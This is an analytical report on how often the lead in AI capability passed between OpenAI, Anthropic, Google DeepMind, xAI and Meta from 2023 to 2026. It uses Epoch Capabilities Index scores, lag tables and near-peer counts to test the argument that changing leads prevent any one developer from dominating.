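# Changes of lead among American frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026, and the number of close rivals

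## The five developers and the argument from changing leads

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each, at different times, had the most capable AI model available to the public. Two other American companies, xAI and Meta, have come close to the lead, fallen back and come close again. A model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text, images and code so that it can answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Training the strongest models takes so much computing power and skilled labour that few companies attempt it.

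Some observers take the frequent changes of lead as a sign that no single company will dominate AI. Others expect one company to pull far ahead once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Which view is more plausible depends partly on who led and when, and partly on why the rivals have stayed close.

### The five developers

A developer is the company that trains a model. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, already named the same five developers and reported that by October 2024 models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o or slightly outperformed it on some tests.

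OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. According to Contrary Research, in 2019 it moved to a capped-profit structure, which limits what investors can earn, and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on its GPT models. A nonprofit foundation controls the company, which is still private. Make Tech Easier put its value at $852 billion after a funding round in March 2026. In a May story carried by Euronext, Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing.

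Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.

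Google DeepMind is Google's AI division and makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main research group, Google Brain. Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, funds it from the wider business's earnings, so it has no outside backers of its own.

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. Its models are called Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

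Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has run an AI research laboratory since 2013. It became a serious competitor with Llama, a model family whose trained weights anyone could download, and has since moved to a newer family, Muse. Like Google, Meta is a listed company that funds its models with advertising revenue. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

### Frontier, lag and near-peer

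The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or close to that level. Developers and outside testers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, then checks whether the model's change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A benchmark on which scores approach the maximum that quickly cannot compare models over a longer period, so researchers also combine many benchmarks into composite scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses more than 50.

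A model is released when the public can first use it. A stronger model that a developer keeps for its own staff does not move the frontier in this sense. When a new model takes the top score, it becomes the leading model, but the leading developer changes only if the new model comes from a different company.

A developer's lag is the number of months since another developer first released a public model that beat its best score so far. The leader's lag is zero. A near-peer is a developer with a lag of six months or less, and a stricter test uses three months.

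Suppose developer C leads with a score of 140 until 1 October, when developer A releases a model that scores 145. Developer B enters the following March.

| Date | What happens | A's lag | B's lag | C's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | A releases a model scoring 145 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 January | A releases a model scoring 150 | 0 | – | 3 |
| 1 March | B releases a model scoring 148 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
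| 1 May | No release | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 June | B releases a model scoring 153 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 July | No release | 1 | 0 | 9 |

On 1 May B is only two points behind A, and it is a near-peer by the six-month test but not by the three-month one. Its lag has doubled since March because B released nothing in that time. A month later B leads. Lag therefore rises and falls with the release cycle, the time between one developer's successive leading models, so a count of near-peers on a single day can mislead. The leading model changes three times in the example (October, January and June), but the leading developer changes only twice, because in January A replaced its own model.

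Closeness of this kind can have two sorts of cause. Structural parity is closeness produced by lasting features of the industry, so it would return after a disturbance. If researchers move freely between developers and take their methods with them, for example, a developer that slips a year behind can catch up by hiring. Rivals may also be close because of temporary conditions, such as easy funding or rented computing power. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, both of which sell competing models, and Lichtenberg notes Anthropic's warning to investors that these suppliers may put their own computing needs first. The two sorts of cause can look the same on a chart of scores for years. A disruption, such as a loss of funding or a supplier's withdrawal, would help distinguish them, because structural parity would return afterwards.

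### The argument and its holders

The argument from changing leads runs as follows.

1. The lead keeps changing hands.
2. It does so because several developers are able to reach the top.
3. That ability will last as AI grows stronger.
4. So no single developer will gain power over the rest.

David Sacks, a technology investor and then White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, made a version of this argument on X on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post. Sacks was disputing the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He observed that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and that their makers kept leapfrogging one another, which, he wrote, "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid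 take-off". On this reasoning, a rapid take-off would stop the developers from changing places, and because they still do, none has occurred.

Sacks supported the second premise by pointing to five major American companies "vigorously competing on frontier models". For the conclusion, he quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who reasoned that many models of similar ability, held by many factions, should lead to a balance of power. Sacks also welcomed this because he most feared an alliance of corporate and state power, and he thought several strong private companies would make one harder to form.

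Sacks was much more careful about the third premise. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and he acknowledged that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended. The boom is a temporary condition in the sense above, and Sacks named it himself. The four-step argument is therefore stronger than what he wrote, since he described what had held "so far" and did not guarantee that it would last. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded more broadly that fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. The economist Tyler Cowen, who republished the post on Marginal Revolution, agreed with Sacks and added that GPT-5 counted against the more extreme scenarios, including utopian ones.

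The view predates the models now used to illustrate it. Kokotajlo (2019) set it out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* in order to dispute it, and noted that its proponents often cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In that version, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Progress should resemble the Industrial Revolution, spreading among many projects through trade and theft. Other projects would always be only slightly weaker than the front-runner, and coalitions would form against it. The point about coalitions supports the conclusion even if the lead never changes, because one developer could stay ahead for years and still face a coalition of rivals too strong to overrule.

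Parker Whitfill, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more specific reason to believe the third premise. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for the two generations in between. On this account, self-improving AI would help the followers, provided they can get access to the leader's model. Whitfill acknowledges that OpenAI might forbid GPT-8 to help competitors, but doubts that this refutes the argument.

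Customers who are willing to switch models keep a market open for any developer that catches up. In spring 2026 Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described an industry whose leaders change every few months, and reported that corporate technology departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant developer would be the bigger worry.

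### The expectation that one developer pulls away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for the opposing view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He argued that progress should speed up sharply past a crossover point, after which the system makes most of the improvements to itself. A project that reached strong superintelligence only months before the next one might then have time to stop all its rivals. Bostrom thought this could happen even if the take-off was not fast.

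A short lag might matter more in future than it does now, because the same lag leaves a larger gap in capability when capability grows faster. If capability on some measure doubles every *d* months, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times that of a developer *L* months behind. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. On this measure, a six-month lag meant a factor of 1.8 at the old rate and means a factor of 2.8 at the new one.

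*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, takes this much further. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals, so some of them would count as near-peers. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by mid-2027 it has automated most of that research and makes progress at ten times the ordinary pace. At that speed, a three-month lag equals 30 months of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo and Alexander can therefore accept that competition is close now and still dispute the third premise.

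Some developers have told investors much the same. In a 2023 fundraising pitch, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's 2026 filing as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan. He takes Anthropic to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals without self-improving AI. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, though people still chose which problems to work on.

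Dominance could also come from something other than self-improvement. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower whose technology, use of AI and hardware affect one another. Better technology leads to wider use, wider use yields experience that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions. In some runs, imitation and slow investment eroded the early lead, while in others the feedback passed a threshold and a modest lead became extreme. The model compares whole economies, so its results apply to companies only by analogy, but it describes a way for a leader to become dominant without a rapid take-off.

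### Which evidence bears on which premise

The first premise is a matter of record. Composite scores with release dates show who led and for how long, if one scale can represent general capability. Tests of particular skills, and rankings in which people vote for the answer they prefer, show whether it can. If these measures put different developers first on the same day, some of the apparent changes of lead may come from the choice of measure. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) found such a disagreement between two well-known rankings in October 2026.

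The second premise claims both that several developers are close to the lead and that this is why the lead changes. The lags between developers show how many are close, and it matters whether "several" means two or five; Benaich counts three. The cause is harder to establish, because the lead can also change when a government restriction or a safety review holds back the strongest model. Such a change is evidence of a delay at one company, but little evidence of the next company's strength. Records of restrictions and postponed releases help distinguish these cases, as do the histories of companies that fell behind and tried to recover.

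The third premise concerns the future, so no score can establish it. Economic theory can explain which features of an industry make the lead pass from one firm to another and which make it grow. Past recoveries come closest to testing structural parity, because they show what happened after a disturbance. Figures on computing power, money and staff show how much today's closeness depends on temporary conditions, and which developers would remain if those conditions ended.

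The step from the third premise to the conclusion also needs different evidence, because a developer's power over rivals depends on its customers, capital, control of chips and standing with governments as well as on the quality of its models. A developer could gain that power while rivals' models still matched the scores of its own.

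## Composite scores: who led and for how long

Scores on a benchmark tend to approach the maximum within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare them, even when two models never took the same test. OpenAI led this index for about four fifths of the time between March 2023 and September 2026. Anthropic led three times and Google DeepMind twice, each time for less than three months. xAI and Meta never led.

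### How the index works

The index starts from a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark. Each model has a general capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score, as a share of full marks, is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 155 should score 73%, one at 165 should score 95% and one at 170 should score 98%. Five points of capability add 23 percentage points near the middle of the curve but only three near the top, so an old benchmark hardly separates new models.

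Epoch's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best match all the recorded scores. Models tested on more than one benchmark provide the links between benchmarks, as Epoch AI explains in its overview of the method. If a dozen models were tested on both an old mathematics benchmark and a new one, and all scored much lower on the new one, the fit would give the new one a higher difficulty. Epoch could then compare a 2026 model tested only on the new benchmark with a 2023 model tested only on the old one.

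Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* described an index of nearly 40 benchmarks, and Epoch has added more since. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests, some from independent leaderboards, and some from developers, who may publish only the results that flatter their models. Epoch relies on the first two sources to limit this bias, since their results appear whatever the outcome. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score. Every benchmark must produce a score between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out rankings based on head-to-head votes.

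The scale's numbers are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores other models relative to them. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can reliably complete.

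In theory, ten points on the index mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but the essay *General capability* disputes this. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, and argues that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals. This objection affects the gaps between models more than their order. Stretching the upper part of the scale would widen every gap there but leave the same model in first place.

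The order is more sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Models trained for popular tests can score higher than their general ability warrants, and a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. Google DeepMind funded the paper that sets out the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch owns the index and runs it independently. The results give little reason to suspect favouritism, since Google has led for much less time than OpenAI or Anthropic.

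The frontier on this scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Among models without this training, the best score had risen by only six points a year. Epoch estimated each rate by fitting a straight line to the models that set a new record for their type on release, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, placed the acceleration in April 2024, before any reasoning model was public, so the cause is less certain than the acceleration itself. At 14 points a year, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

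### From leading models to leading developers

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days, according to findings Epoch AI published in July 2026. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

The table below applies the same rule to the September data, counting a model as the leader from its release until another public model scores higher. The days and margins are calculated from Epoch's dates and scores. The last entry stops on 1 September because the data end then.

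| Took the lead | Model | Developer | ECI | Points above previous leader | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | – | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 0.32 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 1.10 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 1.19 | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.20 | 84 |
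| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 6.64 | 96 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 6.03 | 104 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.63 | 1.96 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 2.43 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 0.45 | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.49 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 0.29 | 42 |
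| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.06 | 2.77 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 1.15 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 2.33 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 3.16 | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 0.77 | 84 |

The table lists 104 days for o1, compared with 98 in Epoch's July finding. The figures differ because the September data put the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, while the July figure implies 25 March. The median for the 17 later models is 49 days.

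A new model took the top score 17 times, but the leading developer changed only nine times, because in the other eight cases OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI led for 1,020 of the 1,267 days in the table (about 80%), Anthropic for 208 and Google for 39. GPT-4's long run accounts for a third of OpenAI's total, but OpenAI still led for 73% of the 915 days after Claude 3 Opus first took the lead.

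All nine changes of leading developer were between OpenAI and either Google or Anthropic. OpenAI regained the lead every time it was overtaken except the last, when Anthropic was still ahead at the end of the data. OpenAI's five periods in the lead lasted 352, 72, 200, 216 and 180 days, while no other developer led for more than 84 days at a stretch. The first premise of the argument from changing leads, that the lead keeps changing hands, is therefore true in a narrower sense than the release headlines suggest. Two rivals repeatedly interrupted OpenAI's lead, but the lead did not rotate among five developers, or even evenly among three.

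How long a model leads also depends on when the next strong model comes out, which may have little to do with the size of its lead. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous leader by 2.77 points, a larger margin than any Claude model achieved, but lost the lead after 23 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead by 1.20 points and held it for 84 days. Google's small share of days in the lead is therefore a poor measure of how good its models were on release.

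OpenAI led for 200 days from September 2024 because it was the first to bring a new training method for reasoning models to the public. The period began with o1-mini, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.64 points, the widest margin in the table. Among models without reasoning, OpenAI was behind for much of the same period. Google released the best such model on 24 September 2024, Anthropic passed it in October, and Google was ahead again from December until OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Google took the overall lead six months after o1-mini with a reasoning model of its own.

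### How firm the changes of lead are

Epoch AI records a change at the top whenever a model's central score exceeds the previous best, however small the margin. Each score has an error range, which is meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. Epoch gives Fable 5 a range of 159.33 to 165.76 and GPT-5.5 Pro a range of 158.95 to 164.88, so the two ranges are nearly the same. At the recent pace, scores take five and a half months to rise by the width of Fable 5's range.

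Only two of the 17 new leaders, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, had an error range entirely above the previous leader's score and range, and only o1-mini changed which developer led. Models with overlapping ranges may still differ in ability. Epoch scores all the models in one joint calculation, so an error in a shared benchmark can move two scores in the same direction, and the difference between them may be more certain than either score. Epoch measures the index's uncertainty by refitting it on 500 random resamples of the data. Counting how many of those refits put the new model ahead would be a sounder test of a lead.

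Recalculation is a second source of doubt. Because the scores are fitted jointly, adding benchmarks and models can change the scores of older models whose own results have stayed the same. Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.57 in the data behind the July finding and 152.56 in the September data, a fall of two points. In five of the nine changes of leading developer, the new leader's margin was smaller than that.

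The latest of the nine shows the effect most clearly. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, giving Anthropic its first lead in over a year. In the data published with the July finding, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, and Epoch AI described it as the current leader. By 1 September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.48 to 161.71, so the order had reversed twice within three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions that seven newly added benchmarks began to feed the index around the start of July. Such additions can move scores, though Epoch does not attribute this reversal to them.

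Anthropic's lead in summer 2026 therefore depends on the version of the index. If Fable 5 drops out of the list of leaders, GPT-5.5 Pro holds first place until 1 September, because no other model in the data scores higher. Its lead would then last 131 days, the second-longest after GPT-4's. Anthropic's last day in front would be 11 September 2024, and OpenAI's share of all days would rise from about 80% to 87%. Another small recalculation could restore an Anthropic lead, since Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, scored 161.59, only 0.12 points below GPT-5.5 Pro.

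The next table shows this count beside two others. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by even less than Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro, so the third row leaves out both leads. The fourth row is much stricter, and a change of lead counts only if the bottom of the new model's error range is above the top of the current leader's.

| Rule | OpenAI, days | Anthropic, days | Google, days | Changes of leading developer |
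|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score counts | 1,020 (80.5%) | 208 (16.4%) | 39 (3.1%) | 9 |
| Without Fable 5's lead | 1,104 (87.1%) | 124 (9.8%) | 39 (3.1%) | 8 |
| Without the leads of Fable 5 and Claude 3 Opus | 1,144 (90.3%) | 84 (6.6%) | 39 (3.1%) | 6 |
| Only if error ranges do not overlap | 1,160 (91.6%) | 0 | 107 (8.4%) | 2 |

Under the strict rule, GPT-4's lead lasts 548 days and Anthropic never leads. Google keeps one lead, with Gemini 3 Pro, partly because Epoch uses GPT-5 as a fixed point on the scale. GPT-5 therefore has no error range in the September data, and Gemini 3 Pro only had to clear a score of exactly 150. If GPT-5 had an error range of ordinary width, Google would probably lose this lead too.

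The strict rule is too harsh to describe the industry fairly. Under it, GPT-5.4 Pro would still be the leader on 1 September, although Fable 5's central score was almost four points higher. Epoch expects that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads "moderately". The true number of changes of leading developer is probably between the two and the nine in the table. In every row, OpenAI led for at least 80% of the days.

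Because the scores are uncertain, there may also have been leads that the central scores do not show. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with a score of 146.91, against 147.51 for o3-pro, then the leader. That 0.60-point gap is smaller than Fable 5's margin over GPT-5.5 Pro. If Grok 4 had come out slightly ahead, xAI would have led for 29 days, until GPT-5 arrived, and the leading developer would have changed 11 times. Meta came within about a point of the lead in July 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B scored 128.97 against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither xAI nor Meta ever held a clear lead, but either may have had the best public model at some point.

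Fable 5's lead is fragile partly because the index treats the Pro versions of some OpenAI models, which use more computation on each answer, as separate models. If every Pro version is left out, Fable 5 beats the ordinary GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points in the July data and by 3.8 in the September data, so the recalculation no longer changes the order. The total days for each developer stay the same as in the main table. However, OpenAI's return to the top in December 2025 becomes fragile, because it would rest on the ordinary GPT-5.2, which beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.25 points.

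OpenAI's lead in 2023 does not depend on small differences, because no other developer's model came within five points of GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus. The order of the leaders from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro is also the same in the July and September versions, so Gemini 3 Pro kept its lead in late 2025 after the recalculation that reversed the order of GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5.

Counting days in the lead can miss a close rival when two developers release models on the same day. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the July data Opus 4.6 scored 155.55, beating the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.72. But GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.85, so Anthropic was credited with no days in the lead. If OpenAI had released nothing until its next model on 5 March, Anthropic would have led for 28 days in that version of the index. In the September data Opus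 4.6 scored just below GPT-5.2 Pro, so Anthropic would not have led even without GPT-5.3 Codex.

### The lead since September 2026

OpenAI regained first place in autumn 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. It scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee reports that Fable 5.1 remained ahead in software engineering. If Fable 5's summer lead counts, the leading developer had now changed at least ten times. Astra's two-point lead is fairly large compared with others in the main table, but a recalculation could erase it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score had already risen by about a point from 161.06 in the September data.

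Both companies then released stronger models. On 17 November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI, without ranking one above the other. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 alone led a separate composite index that same day.

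These later changes can alter the long-run totals only a little. OpenAI's share of time in the lead since March 2023 would be 76% if Anthropic had led on all 77 days between 1 September and 17 November, and 82% if OpenAI had.

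## Composite scores: how many developers stayed close

A list of leaders omits developers that stayed close to the frontier without reaching it. From January 2025 to August 2026, OpenAI was never more than three months behind the best public model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were near-peers on most days, xAI on about half of them and Meta on very few. The number of near-peers moved between one and five in those 20 months, often because of a single release.

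### Four dates compared

The lags below are calculated from Epoch AI's ECI data of 1 September 2026. For example, Google's best model by that date was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 157.12. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, scored 156.22, and the first rival model to score higher than Google's was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, with 158.55. Google's lag was therefore the 180 days from 5 March to 1 September, or 5.9 months, which only just met the six-month test.

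The same steps give the lags of the other developers, in months:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | – | 9.6 |
| 31 July 2024 | 1.3 | 0 | 3.7 | – | 1.3 |
| 31 August 2025 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| 1 September 2026 | 2.8 | 0 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The data contain no xAI model from before December 2024, so the first two rows cover only four developers.

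At the end of 2023 OpenAI had no near-peer. Anthropic, Google and Meta were each 9.6 months behind, the time since the release of GPT-4, which outscored every model they had by the end of the year. Their lags were equal even though their best scores ranged from 121 for Anthropic to 114 for Meta. Meta's true lag may be longer, because the data leave out models from before 2023, and one of those may already have beaten Llama 2.

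Seven months later all four developers were within four months of the lead. Meta had released Llama 3.1-405B the week before and was briefly second, a fraction of a point ahead of OpenAI. By August 2025 xAI had joined the near-peers, and Meta had dropped out because its Llama 4 Maverick scored lower than o1-mini, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier. By September 2026 Meta had recovered most of that ground, while Google and xAI had fallen slightly further behind.

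The number of developers that count as close depends heavily on the cutoff. The next table includes the leader in each count and adds a seven-month test for comparison.

| Longest lag allowed | End of 2023 | July 2024 | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 months | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

On 1 September 2026 the three tests give two, three and five near-peers, so someone could use the same data to describe the industry as a two-company race or as one with five close competitors. The three-month test also shows a change that the six-month test misses. In August 2025 three developers were near-peers of OpenAI by the six-month test, but all of them were between four and five months behind, whereas Meta and OpenAI had been within three months of Anthropic the summer before.

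### Before and after a release

A developer's lag follows its release cycle and is longest just before a release, when the developer may already have a finished model that the public cannot yet use. A snapshot taken then overstates how far behind the developer's technology is.

Meta is the extreme case. On 7 April 2026 its best public model was still Llama 4 Maverick, and its lag was 18.8 months. The next day it released Muse Spark, and its lag fell to 4.6 months. The lag based on Maverick had stopped reflecting what Meta could build long before that release.

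The September 2026 snapshot has the opposite bias. Meta, xAI and Google all released their best models to date between 5 and 13 August, shortly before the 1 September snapshot. On 1 August all three were 7.7 months behind, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the only near-peers.

A daily count avoids having to choose a date. The next table covers the 608 days from 1 January 2025 to 31 August 2026 and uses the six-month test.

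| Near-peers, leader included | Days | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 5% |
| 2 | 85 | 14% |
| 3 | 159 | 26% |
| 4 | 291 | 48% |
| 5 | 41 | 7% |

The number of near-peers was usually four and averaged 3.4. All five developers were near-peers only from 8 April to 18 May 2026, after the release of Muse Spark and before Meta and xAI had both fallen more than six months behind.

OpenAI had no near-peer from 17 October to 17 November 2025, so anyone who counted in those weeks could have concluded that it had pulled away. On 18 November Google released Gemini 3 Pro and took the lead, and six days later Anthropic became a near-peer again with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's month without a near-peer also depended on small differences in score. The best models from Anthropic and xAI at the time had scored 0.13 and 0.15 points less than OpenAI's o3, released in April. If they had scored slightly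 more than o3, their lags would have been measured from June instead of April, and both companies would have stayed near-peers throughout.

The same daily figures show which developers made up the count.

| Developer | Shortest lag, months | Longest lag, months | Share of days as a near-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 2.7 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 7.3 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 8.0 | 82% |
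| xAI | 2.8 | 10.1 | 55% |
| Meta | 4.6 | 18.8 | 7% |

For every developer except OpenAI, the longest lag came on the day before a release. These figures support Benaich's count of three close developers better than Sacks's count of five. xAI is hard to place because it became a near-peer with Grok 2, Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, but its lag grew past six months after each one. Neither Grok 4.5 in July 2026 nor Grok 4.6 in August made it a near-peer.

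Release dates also add some uncertainty. The September data lists Grok 3 under 9 April 2025, when developers outside xAI could first build on it. An earlier Epoch AI dataset also gives a publication date of 17 February. Counting from February would cut xAI's lag at that release from 3.7 months to 2.0 and add 27 days to its time as a near-peer.

### Error ranges in months

The score of a recent top model has an error range of roughly plus or minus two to three points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that equals 1.7 to 2.6 months of progress, so an estimated lag of six months could easily be four or eight.

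The table shows the effect for the three developers near the six-month line in September 2026. It replaces each developer's best score with the top and then the bottom of its error range, and leaves every rival's score unchanged.

| Developer | Best model | Lag at top of range | Lag at central score | Lag at bottom of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
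| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 8.7 |

All five developers would be near-peers if the true values of all three scores were at the top of their ranges, and only Anthropic and OpenAI would be if all three were at the bottom. Both extremes are unlikely, but the count of three for that day could easily be off by one.

The lags in the table change in jumps because the frontier moves in jumps, so they can depend on score differences too small for any benchmark to support. Grok 4.6 scored 156.15, 0.07 points less than GPT-5.3 Codex. With another tenth of a point, the first rival model above it would have been one from March instead of February, and xAI would have become the fourth near-peer. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 0.09 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and without that margin Meta's lag would have been 8.7 months.

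### Measuring against a trend line

Another way to express a score in months is to compare it with the general trend. Epoch AI's straight line through the record-setting models since September 2024 gives a frontier score for every date. A developer's lag is the time since the line passed that developer's best score. With this method, a small change in a score always produces a small change in the lag.

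Google's 157.12 matches the line's value for early February 2026, which puts Google 6.8 months behind on 1 September. By the main method it was 5.9 months behind. A third possibility is to take the gap in points between a developer and the current leader and convert it at the line's slope, about 1.2 points a month. The three methods give these lags for the same day:

| Developer | Since a rival first scored more | Since the trend line passed its score | Gap to the leader, converted |
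|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.9 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| xAI | 6.8 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Near-peers | 3 | 2 | 4 |

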